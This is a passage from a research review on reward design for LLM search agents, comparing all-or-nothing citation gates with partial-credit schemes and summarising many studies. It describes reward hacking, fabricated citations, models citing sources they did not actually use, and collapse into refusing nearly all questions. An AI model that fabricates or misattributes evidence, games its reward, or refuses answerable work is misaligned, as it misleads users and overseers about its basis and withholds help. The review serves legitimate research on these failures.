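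BrowseComp scores measure whether answers are correct, not whether evidence supports them. To examine support, the researchers took questions that all three versions of the larger model had solved, which averaged 10.1 rubrics each. The C-GRPO agent satisfied 5.2 of them, compared with 4.5 after imitation alone and 4.0 after outcome-only training. About half of the facts still lacked a documented link to the answer, so a gate that required every rubric would probably have rejected most of these answers. This supports the argument that gates make rewards rare on long questions.

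Grading against a fixed list seems compatible with fuller answers, at least on DeepResearch Bench, which tests the writing of long research reports. A judge model scored the larger C-GRPO agent 39.75 for comprehensiveness, compared with 36.10 for the outcome-only agent.

All these comparisons are with outcome-only training, so they show that giving partial credit for evidence can work better than ignoring it, but not that it works better than an all-or-nothing gate.

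### What an unsupported answer still earns

Supporters of a gate object that C-GRPO lets a correct answer with no valid citations keep 70% of the reward. Whether training reinforces such an answer depends on the other rollouts in its group. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct but unsupported, and every other correct rollout earns the full reward. The unsupported answer falls below the group mean only if at least six of the eight rollouts are correct. On harder questions, where fewer are correct, it stays above the mean and becomes more probable. C-GRPO therefore reinforces unsupported answers most on the questions where the model is least reliable.

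A larger α would reduce this problem, but when the researchers raised it to 0.5 for the smaller model, the model's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5 to 17.0, and its score on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, fell from 50.2 to 42.4. They conclude that too much weight on the rubrics distracts the model from finding the right answer. They report no results for α above 0.5, so it is unclear what would happen at α = 1, where a correct answer with no support would receive no reward.

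The reward also fails to penalise individual bad citations. The judge compares each statement with the combined text of all the cited pages, so an invented address adds no text but does not lower the reward if the other pages support the statement. An extra real page can only help, so the program reads at most 20 cited addresses to stop agents from citing huge numbers of pages. The larger C-GRPO agent cited only 4.3 pages on average on the questions that all versions solved.

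C-GRPO gives partial credit only for evidence, and only when the answer is correct. When the researchers gave wrong answers rubric credit too, the smaller model's BrowseComp score fell to 13.3, lower than after imitation alone. Supporters of a gate find the same weakness in summed rewards, where a wrong answer with good citations can score above the group mean.

Partial credit limits the damage from a single mistaken verdict. The researchers reviewed 164 rubric verdicts by hand and found the judge was right about support 95.1% of the time. If its errors are independent, about 40% of answers with ten rubrics will get at least one wrong verdict. One wrong verdict out of ten usually changes the reward by a few hundredths under C-GRPO, but it can remove the entire reward under an all-or-nothing gate.

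### Credit for intermediate steps

Other researchers grade the work that leads to an answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with VERITAS, which trains a 7-billion-parameter search agent. A correct answer earns 1 point. The agent can earn up to 0.05 more if its reasoning uses the text it has just retrieved, and up to 0.02 more if its answer follows from that reasoning. A correct answer that earns neither bonus still gets about 93% of the maximum reward, so VERITAS is even more lenient than C-GRPO.

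The researchers kept these bonuses small because weights above 0.05 hurt performance. Introducing the bonuses at the start of training slightly reduced accuracy, so they rewarded only correctness during the first pass through the data and then phased in the bonuses. Across seven benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.5%, and the average score for reasoning grounded in retrieved text rose from 0.608 to 0.693. However, the model that scored this grounding had also supplied the reward, so part of the second gain may reflect that model's scoring biases.

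VeriGraph, by Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), applies step credit to data analysis. The agent builds a graph that links each conclusion to the calculations and data behind it. Its reward is the sum of three scores: the share of its code that runs, the average validity of its inferences, and a judge's score for the final answer and its evidence.

A valid inference scores +1 and an invalid one −0.5, while an answer with no inferences scores 0 on that part. Making a single inference therefore has a higher expected score than making none if it has more than a one-in-three chance of passing. But this part of the reward is an average, so an agent with several sound inferences can raise its expected score by leaving out a doubtful one. Because the parts of the reward are added together, an agent can also earn up to two of the three available points with a wrong answer.

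In the tests, this risk did not outweigh the benefits. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.68 overall, compared with 65.35 when the researchers rewarded only the outcome. Its grounding rate, the share of claims that a reader can recover from the evidence provided, was 87.61%, compared with 76.46% under the outcome-only reward. Another version, whose imitation training included single steps but no complete tasks, had a grounding rate of 95.01% but an overall score of 37.78. An agent can support nearly everything it writes and still fail at the task, so neither a gate nor partial credit can rely on support alone.

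Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) developed ViStep-RL for agents that work through series of images. An episode counts as complete only if the agent satisfies every required subgoal, including the final answer. During training, however, the agent gets credit for each increase in the share of subgoals it has verified and is penalized for errors. It gets no further credit for keeping old evidence. *EG-GRPO* (2026) applies a similar rule to search agents, rewarding each required piece of evidence only when the agent first finds it.

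A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ViStep-RL completed 60.0% of episodes under the strict test, compared with 48.5% when trained with ordinary GRPO and a reward for the final answer. Part of this gain came from a change in how the algorithm updates individual actions. When both versions included that change, the graded reward raised strict completion from 53.5% to 60.0%. Partial credit can therefore help a model pass an all-or-nothing test. The comparison does not show whether training on the strict test would have worked as well.

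Some designs add a narrow all-or-nothing condition to a graded reward. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), an agent earns credit for each useful new fact it records, but its final reward is 0 if it answers without having recorded any. This penalizes answers with no evidence without punishing every imperfect answer.

### Credit for declining to answer

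Refusing to answer is the extreme form of saying less, and it is the right response when the evidence is missing. But even a small reward for refusing can teach a model to refuse almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave a 7-billion-parameter search agent 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal. Without prior imitation training, the agent learned to refuse 99.9% of questions. The same model reached 49.3% accuracy with no reward for refusing, so it could learn the task.

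Group-relative training helps explain this collapse. In a group with no correct answers, a refusal worth 0.05 is the best result, so training reinforces it. A hard gate would make refusal the best result in more groups, because correct answers with a bad citation would also earn 0. If only 6% of answers pass, as in the 20-item example, refusing earns more on average than trying to answer whenever the refusal reward is above 0.06.

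Imitation training lessened the problem. With a refusal reward of 0.2, the agent refused 23.9% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%. To solve this, the researchers adjust the refusal reward for each question according to how often the model could already answer it.

In FaithRL, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise wrong answers instead. They prove, for an idealised model, that minimising false answers alone leads it to refuse questions it could answer, while maximising correct answers alone leads it to guess. In their reward, a correct answer earns y, the starting model's rate of false answers, and a false answer loses x, its rate of correct answers. Refusing an answerable question earns 0, and refusing an unanswerable one counts as a correct answer.

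If a model answers an answerable question with probability q of being right, its expected reward is qy − (1 − q)x, which is positive when q is greater than x/(x + y). On the benchmark used for training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with 54.1% correct answers (x) and 32.8% false answers (y), so its expected reward for answering is positive only if it has more than about a 62% chance of being right.

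FaithRL also changes which steps the model learns from. In successful rollouts, training reinforces only the steps that the evidence supports, and in failed ones it penalises only the unsupported steps. This addresses the complaint that penalising a whole rollout for one slip makes its sound steps less probable. Across three benchmarks, the Llama model trained with FaithRL gave 84.3% correct answers and 9.8% false ones, compared with 80.7% and 16.1% after ordinary GRPO.

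Step credit was not enough by itself. When Gui and colleagues added it to GRPO without the new reward for answers and refusals, a second model's correct answers fell from 82.8% to 77.8%. With both changes, that model's correct answers were at 82.4%, and its false answers fell from 14.4% to 7.3%. The method needs questions for which someone has already identified the necessary evidence.

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reward a refusal only when they know it is justified. They remove the supporting passages from half of their training questions, and the model must decide whether the text it is given is sufficient to answer. A valid format earns 0.5, and the right decision earns another 1. If the model correctly decides to answer, it also earns a graded score for its evidence and its answer. A wrong decision stops the scoring at 0.5. The model must therefore pass each stage before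 the next is scored, but it can earn partial credit in the last one.

They argue that these continuous scores guarantee some variation within each group, so every question provides a learning signal. This doesn't hold for questions without sufficient evidence, where the only possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1.5. If all eight rollouts correctly refuse, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question.

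Even rewarding justified refusals can involve a trade-off. On questions about research papers, GRACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success at recognising insufficient evidence from 42.23% to 74.90%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 78.83% to 74.25%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, both measures improved. TrustAlign, an earlier method that trains on preferences, made the same model far more cautious. The model then declined 96.57% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but correctly answered only 11.49% of the answerable ones.

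### The gate's reply: supervised training first

Supporters of a gate can answer the complaint that rewards are too rare by first training the model to pass it. Yu and colleagues did this with TRACER. At its estimated starting success rate of 57%, about one in a thousand groups of eight attempts would earn no reward.

Answers also pass the gate more often as the model improves. After reinforcement learning, 93.61% of TRACER's answers passed every check, which implies a pass rate of about 97.5% per record. If that rate held for longer answers, about 60% of those with 20 records would pass, compared with 14% before.

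Graded rewards often need supervised training first too, so this need isn't a disadvantage of the all-or-nothing gate alone. Jin and colleagues used about 36,000 examples to prepare VeriGraph's model because its graded reward would otherwise have been too sparse to learn from.

But a gate needs more preparation for longer answers. For half of all answers to pass, each item must pass about 93% of the time in a 10-item answer, 97% in a 20-item answer and 99% in a 50-item answer. After imitation training, the larger CaRR model was far below these rates, satisfying fewer than half of the rubrics even on questions it had solved. Supervised training also doesn't remove the incentive to omit claims. It weakens that incentive for claims the model has learned to support reliably, but the model is still better off omitting a useful inference that the verifier often rejects.

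## The case that a valid citation does not show the evidence was used

Hard gates and partial credit both reward a model for citing sources that support its claims. Some researchers object that this doesn't test whether the model used those sources. A model that already knows when Yamaha entered motorcycle racing can write the date from memory, then find a passage in its search results that agrees and cite it. This citation would pass every check in TRACER's reward. The TRACER paper acknowledges that a valid record doesn't prove the model used the evidence to produce its answer. Critics want the reward to depend on whether the model's answer would have changed if the evidence had been different.

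### How often models cite sources they did not use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents found by a search. They call a citation correct if its source supports the claim, and faithful only if the source also influenced what the model wrote. They found that up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

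In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated their test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary.

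The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Other teams had trained three search agents from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. Two did not differ measurably from the original model, and the third was 3 points worse on the web questions. The study could detect changes of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

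These results show that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read the Ledger article both times and cited badly the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage contains the copied words, so citing it could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test in *Cited but Unused*. They looked for a number, such as a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that uses the passages should now give the false number, while one that answers from memory should repeat the original. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory.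 The four largest models cited a source for 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as for claims that came from the passages.

The rate depends on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% for shifts of two to five years and 16.3% for shifts of more than a century. A model may therefore use a passage normally and reject it only when an edit makes it implausible. This test would count that rejection as answering from memory.

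Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment classifiers did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of claim apart, and they argue that no check for support could distinguish them. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the edited passages no longer contained the dates that the model gave from memory. Good classifiers should have rejected those citations, so the failure mainly shows that these ones overlooked a changed number. But the argument holds for ordinary passages. When the source and the model's memory agree, the source supports the claim whichever of the two the model used, so a check for support cannot show which it was.

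### Tool-call hacking

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, argue that ordinary rewards encourage this behaviour in deep research agents, which search several sources over many steps. Those rewards usually combine scores for correct formatting and the final answer. Ma and colleagues define tool-call hacking as earning a high reward of this kind while the agent's reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what its tools return. They apply the term only to retrieval tools, because errors in code or arithmetic are usually visible in the result.

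They describe two symptoms. The agent overuses one tool or a fixed pattern of calls, and its reasoning and answers don't change when someone alters the content of its search results in a way that should matter.

DeepResearcher+, an earlier agent retrained with a larger set of tools, overused web search. Searches made up 94.6% of its tool calls, and only 3.2% of calls opened a page to read it. But an agent can use one tool constantly and still read the results carefully, so these figures don't establish that it ignored the evidence.

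The paper illustrates the other symptom with a single case. The researchers replaced a tool's output with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and carried on, while an agent trained with the researchers' own method marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. The researchers say the contrast held across questions, but they don't report how often either agent's answers changed when the evidence did.

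### How Proof-of-Use rewards dependence

Proof-of-Use (PoU) is a proposed remedy. Every retrieved page or paragraph gets an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must begin its next step by stating whether the results were helpful (yes or no) and listing the identifiers of the results it relies on. It then reasons and chooses its next action. The total reward is the average of a citation reward, a perturbation reward and an answer reward, or −1 if the overall format is invalid.

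The **citation reward** gives a step +1 if the verdict and citations are well formed and consistent with each other, and every cited identifier exists in the tool's results. Otherwise the step gets −1. To be consistent, a "yes" needs at least one citation and a "no" must have none. The program averages the scores over the rollout, so a rollout with three valid steps and one invalid step earns partial credit of 0.5. The reward doesn't test whether the cited results support the verdict. An agent that always answered "no" and cited nothing would get the full citation reward.

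The **perturbation reward** is meant to test dependence. The program picks one step with a valid citation score at random, changes the evidence, and measures how the probability of a "yes" verdict changes:

reward = s × (q′ − q)

Here q is the probability of "yes" with the real results and q′ is the probability with the altered ones. If the agent's verdict was "yes", the program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic and sets s to −1, so the reward is positive if the probability falls. If the verdict was "no", the program replaces one of the results with a lure, a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant but that may be false, and sets s to +1, so the reward is positive if the probability rises.

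Suppose an agent searches for the year Yamaha entered racing and finds a page on the company's racing history. It marks the page as helpful with a probability of 0.90. The program replaces the page's text with a passage about gardening. If the probability falls to 0.20, the reward is −1 × (0.20 − 0.90) = 0.70. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Original verdict | Change to the evidence | q | q′ | Reward |
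|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Cited text replaced with unrelated text | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| Helpful | Cited text replaced with unrelated text | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Not helpful | Plausible lure inserted | 0.10 | 0.75 | +0.65 |

The **answer reward** combines two scores between 0 and 1. For answer support, a language model judges how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. For correctness, a language model compares the answer with a reference. The reward is α × support + (1 − α) × correctness, and the weight α falls as the agent improves:

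α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c)))

In this formula, c is a running average of correctness, τ is a threshold, and κ sets how sharply the weight shifts. With illustrative values of τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, α is 0.88 when average correctness is 0.3 and 0.12 when it is 0.7. The agent can therefore still learn to give answers that its evidence supports early in training, when correct answers are rare, and correctness matters more later.

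PoU adds its rewards together, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. Suppose two rollouts both have perfect citation scores and an answer-support score of 0.8. One gives the correct answer, but its verdict barely responds to the altered evidence, so it earns only 0.05 for that response. The other gives a wrong answer, but its verdict responds strongly and earns 0.70. When α is 0.5, the correct rollout earns 0.65 in total and the wrong one earns 0.70. Later in training, when α is close to 0, they earn about 0.68 and 0.57, so the correct rollout gets the higher reward even though its verdict barely responds to the evidence. Its total is never more than about 0.22 below that of an equally correct rollout whose verdict does respond.

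### What Proof-of-Use achieved

Ma and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate research sessions written by GPT-5, then trained it on the PoU reward with GRPO. They used training questions from HotpotQA and a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA (2Wiki), and tested on those two and five others. The table shows scores out of 100 from a language model that judged the answers. DeepResearcher+ had the same tools as PoU but only the standard rewards for format and correctness.

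| Benchmark | PoU imitation only | DeepResearcher+ | PoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45.5 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2Wiki | 41.9 | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 56.0 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 60.6 | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 12.4 | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 35.2 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 41.4 | 54.5 | 61.2 |

PoU led on every benchmark. Part of its lead on HotpotQA is due to the extra tools making DeepResearcher worse. With only web tools, DeepResearcher scored 64.3. On 2Wiki, the version with only web tools scored 66.6, so PoU's lead there remains large. When the researchers added a distracting, irrelevant tool to a set of biomedical questions, PoU's score fell by 1.7 points and DeepResearcher's by 7.1.

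The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation reward, because PoU also had a different format, a citation reward, an answer-support reward and the sessions from GPT-5. Ma and colleagues describe no similar preparation for DeepResearcher+.

Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, appear only as learning curves. Testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training more stable and raised the final score. Keeping the balance between support and correctness fixed slowed learning and lowered the final score. Removing the answer-support score made training unstable and often caused it to collapse. The researchers also plot a version without the perturbation reward, the most direct test of their argument, but don't discuss its result.

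### What a perturbation can miss

The perturbation reward depends on the probability of one word, usually at one step. Since the replacement text is about an unrelated topic, an agent can earn the reward by learning to recognise whether a passage is relevant. It could reject the passage about gardening, accept the one about racing, and still take the date from memory. PoU's resistance to irrelevant tools is equally consistent with this explanation and with genuine reliance on evidence. A stricter test would change only the date in the racing passage and check whether the answer changed.

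Higher scores don't show that the evidence was used either. An agent could answer more questions correctly because it searches better or chooses better tools, and a model that answers correctly from memory gets the same score as one that reads the evidence.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, test more of what the agent writes. They compute the probability of the reasoning and search query that the agent produced after reading some results, first with the results visible and then with the model prevented from attending to them. The reward is the average difference in log-probability per token. If the average is −1.2 with the results visible and −1.7 with them hidden, the reward is 0.5. A correct judgement of relevance is no longer enough to earn a high reward. But an agent could still earn one by summarising the results and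 then answer from memory, because names and phrases copied from the results would also be less probable without them.

A related loophole arises when a reward measures how probable the right answer is given everything the agent has written. The agent can raise this probability by hinting at possible answers in its own reasoning, even when its search has failed. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) excludes these hints by computing the probability from only the question and the retrieved documents. The resulting reward measures how useful the documents are, but not whether the agent used them.

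The removal test is weak too, because a model can find the same fact elsewhere when its source is deleted. Abbas and colleagues measured how well several methods ranked claims from memory above claims from passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, averaged about 0.79. Even these mostly detected what the model already knew. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the tested claims without any passages, but it still followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. At best, 45% of flagged claims came from memory, so a reward that penalised flagged claims would punish honest citations more often than dishonest ones.

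Rewarding a model directly on the edited passages would teach it to repeat false information. PoU's lures carry the same risk, because the agent gets more reward for becoming confident in a passage that may be invented. In about a quarter of cases with edited passages, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reported the false date, gave the date it remembered, and objected that the source appeared to be wrong. This response seems better for readers, and a reward for dependence would need to count it as using the evidence.

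### Whether correct answers require reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether rewarding correct answers makes a model depend on the reasoning it writes before answering. Their study isn't about citations, but it tests the assumption that a model rewarded for results will learn to use the steps meant to produce them.

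Causal importance measures how much the reasoning affects the model's final answer. The reasoning is cut off after each token, and the model is forced to answer at that point. If its final answer is already as probable near the start as at the end, the reasoning had little effect and the score is close to 0. To measure sufficiency, the answer is removed from the reasoning and another model tries to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer.

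Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 40 tasks, such as puzzles and arithmetic, with an outcome-only reward. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. To check whether the reasoning was necessary, they also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were more accurate by an average of 18 percentage points.

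Outcome rewards increased dependence on reasoning in some cases. On difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, and the causal importance of the reasoning rose from 0.23 to 0.51. This suggests that a model learns to depend on its reasoning when it can't succeed without it.

The same may be true of evidence. Abbas and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory in 13.2% of cases where it could produce the claim without passages, but in only 2.9% of cases where it couldn't. Training a model on questions it can't answer from memory might therefore encourage it to rely on sources even without a special reward for doing so, though neither study tested this.

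Direct rewards also worked for reasoning when Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added either measure to the reward for correct answers. Both measures generally rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, training the model on 64 worked solutions before reinforcement learning raised causal importance to about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the worked solutions.

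But reasoning can be causally important to an answer and still be bad. One task asks for the fewest swaps needed to make a string of zeros and ones alternate. A model trained to make its reasoning more causally important wrote out two lists of seemingly arbitrary numbers and took its answer, 557, from them. A reward for dependence on evidence would have the same weakness, so it would have to supplement a check for support.

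### Sources that influence an answer without appearing in it

A model can also use sources that it doesn't cite. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) built a system that separately measures whether an answer is correct, whether its citations match the documents that human annotators marked as necessary, and whether removing each document changes the output. They ran a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. It answered 53.53% correctly, and its citations had an average F1 score of 71.55%.

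The researchers switched off the removal test for this run because it would have required about 11 generations per question. Their evidence of uncited influence comes from one example, which asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the right two documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. They classified one cited document as influential and the other as weak, and seven of the eight uncited documents as influential.

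They suggest that passages about other American filmmakers helped the model settle on its answer. The scores are weak evidence for this. The influence score runs from 0 to 1, with 80% of the weight on changes in the answer's words and 20% on changes in its citations. The average score in this example was 0.97, so removing almost any document changed nearly everything in the output. If the average covers all ten documents, even the cited document they classified as weak must have scored at least 0.65. It counted as weak only because the threshold is normally the median score for that question. The example may instead show that a small model's wording is unstable, and the researchers ran no control in which they changed something irrelevant.

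The general point is still plausible. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) make it in *Why Neighborhoods Matter* about agents that explore a network of linked facts before answering. They argue that citations should account for items an agent visited but didn't cite, because those items may also have influenced the answer. A hard gate can't detect such omissions because it checks only the records the model wrote.

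### When a supporting source is enough

Defenders of ordinary citation checks can reply that a supporting source lets a reader verify the claim, whether or not the model used it. Historians often remember a fact and look up a reference afterwards, and readers don't consider the reference worthless.

Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it didn't produce. This seems wrong if the question is whether the claim is true. If a reliable page gives the year that Yamaha entered racing, it is evidence for that year whether or not the model read it before answering. It can even be better evidence if the model hadn't read it, because the model's memory and the page may be partly independent sources. The main danger is selective citation, since if five pages disagree and the model cites the one that matches its memory, the citation hides the disagreement.

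Support is therefore usually enough for looking up a fact, writing a reference article or checking a quotation, provided that the source is reliable and someone reads it, which many readers may not do. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, an essay on citations in AI answers, describes a 2025 study in which people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were randomly chosen. People who opened the citations trusted the answers less.

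A citation can support an answer without showing why the system gave it. If a company withdraws a faulty document, it may want to find every answer that the document influenced, including those that never cited it. An investigator who suspects that someone planted a misleading page may want to do the same for that page. If an assistant recommends refusing a loan and cites a policy that supports the refusal, the citation doesn't show that the policy was the reason.

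Whether a model's answers depend on the sources it cites also matters for predicting how it will behave on new questions. A model that has learned to answer from memory and then find a matching source will do well in training wherever its memory is accurate. When a company changes its refund policy, that model may keep giving the old terms, even with the new policy in its search results. A reliable check of whether the source supports the answer would catch the mismatch, but the user would still not get the right answer.

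## Does a hard gate reduce fabricated citations?

A citation check is useful if it reduces false citations, even if it can't show why a model gave its answer. But if false citations drop after training with a hard gate, the cause may be the checking itself rather than withholding the whole reward when one citation fails. Few experiments separate these effects. Some researchers also define fabrication as citing references that don't exist, while others define it as making claims that the cited text doesn't support, so their percentages are not comparable.

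### What models do when nobody checks

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how often models invent references when they must cite from memory, without a search tool. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation.

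Twelve open-weight checkpoints (saved versions of models) answered every question. They came from three model families with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, trained only to predict text, and three post-trained versions: one after imitation training, one after preference training, and the final release. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake, so an answer with no citations counted as not fabricated.

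The table gives the estimated share of fabricated answers with a neutral prompt and with one that asked for at least two academic citations.

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tried a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The fabrication rate of post-trained models was 28.4 points higher when the prompt asked for citations than when it asked only for a long answer.

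The 13-billion-parameter base model cited something in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for its final release, so the low fabrication rates for base models don't show that they are more careful. Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, including a 72-billion-parameter base model whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Across all fifteen checkpoints, the difference between post-trained and base models was still 41.5 points.

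The direction of these results is more certain than their size. The analysis as first registered gives a difference of 33.5 points. The 47.8-point figure includes a correction that Naboulsi made after finding that the database check had accepted some false references. A language model classified the doubtful cases, and in a sample that Naboulsi alone checked by hand, about a fifth of the citations it had classified as fabricated were real.

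### Reward hacking or following instructions

These results fit a reward-hacking explanation. If the people or models scoring answers during post-training favoured those that looked well sourced, but didn't look up the sources, an invented reference would have raised the score as much as a real one. Naboulsi built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the final version of one model higher than its base version in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6% of pairs with equal numbers of citations. A reward that only counted citations would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. This doesn't show that any developer used such a reward.

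Naboulsi had also registered a more specific prediction, that a learned incentive to fabricate would make fabrication rise most steeply for rarely cited works. A model is unlikely to remember such a work, so it probably can't supply a correct reference for it, just as it can't for a work that doesn't exist. If missing knowledge were the only cause of fabrication, models should behave similarly in both cases.

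Fabrication on questions about rarely cited works rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases, but it also rose on other questions. Each stage of post-training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4. This multiplier was only 9% larger for rarely cited works, a difference that chance could explain. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated multiplier was slightly smaller for rarely cited works. The result is evidence against the idea that models fabricate selectively where the incentive is greatest, but it is consistent with a general habit of supplying references, which would raise fabrication on every kind of question.

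Most of the increase had appeared by the end of imitation training, when the odds of fabrication were about ten times those of the base models. The odds rose to about 17 times the base level after preference training and did not rise further in the final stage. Imitation training doesn't use a reward, so reward hacking can explain the first jump only if the example answers had been chosen for looking well sourced.

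Instruction-following could also explain the results. Suppose a user asks for two references on an obscure court ruling. A model that has learned to do what users ask will supply two, and will make them up if it can't remember any, even if it was never rewarded for fake references. The prompt asking for a longer answer rules out length as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out instruction-following. Naboulsi concludes that separating the effect of instruction-following from that of rewarding fake references would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

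### MedAgent-R1's reward

Chen, Zhang and Cai changed the reward in this way for MedAgent-R1, a search agent for medical exam questions. The agent searches clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts, then writes a short evidence summary and gives its answer. Each claim in the summary should cite a numbered search result. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate 38,000 sessions they had filtered for correct answers and supported claims, then applied GRPO with different rewards.

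To score a claim, a trained classifier estimates the probability that each cited result entails it, and the claim gets the highest of these probabilities. A claim with no citation gets 0. If every claim scores above 0.7, the faithfulness score is the average of the claim scores. If any claim falls short, the faithfulness score for the whole answer is −0.5. The total reward is:

R = correct × gate + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × relevance + 0.1 × conciseness

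"Correct" is 1 or 0, and the gate is 1 if the faithfulness score is positive and 0 otherwise. Relevance is the share of searches that return relevant text. Conciseness runs from 0 to −1 and falls as the agent searches more. The gate applies only to the credit for a correct answer, and the other terms are added directly.

Suppose an agent writes three claims after four searches, all of them relevant. Its relevance score is 1 and its conciseness score is −0.5. If all three claims pass with an average of 0.9, the faithfulness score is 0.9.

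| Attempt | Reward with the gate | Reward without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all claims pass | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Correct, one claim fails | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, all claims pass | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, one claim fails | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Without the gate, a correct answer with an unsupported claim gets a higher reward than a wrong answer whose claims are all supported. The gate reverses that order. Unlike TRACER's reward, the gated reward still gives credit for a well-supported wrong answer, so the model can learn to cite better even from a group with no correct answers.

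### What MedAgent-R1 achieved

To measure fabrication, Chen, Zhang and Cai took 200 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. They counted a claim as fabricated if it had no citation or if none of its citations supported it. GPT-5.5 made these judgments, so the agent could not score well merely by learning the quirks of the classifier that had supplied its reward. For each question, three physicians also wrote the claims a good evidence summary should contain. Evidence completeness is an F1 score, out of 100, for how well the agent's claims match the physicians' claims.

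| Training | Accuracy | Fabricated claims | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Outcome-only reward | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full reward without gate or faithfulness score | 74.8% | 28.5% | 61.3 |
| Full reward without gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by 5 points and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. The full reward kept the gain in accuracy and cut the fabrication rate to well below its level after imitation training. The pattern was almost the same for a 14-billion-parameter model, whose fabrication rate was 15.2% after imitation, 30.5% with the outcome-only reward and 4.3% with the full reward. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.5 as the judge, the smaller model's rates were 32.5% with the outcome-only reward and 5.2% with the full reward.

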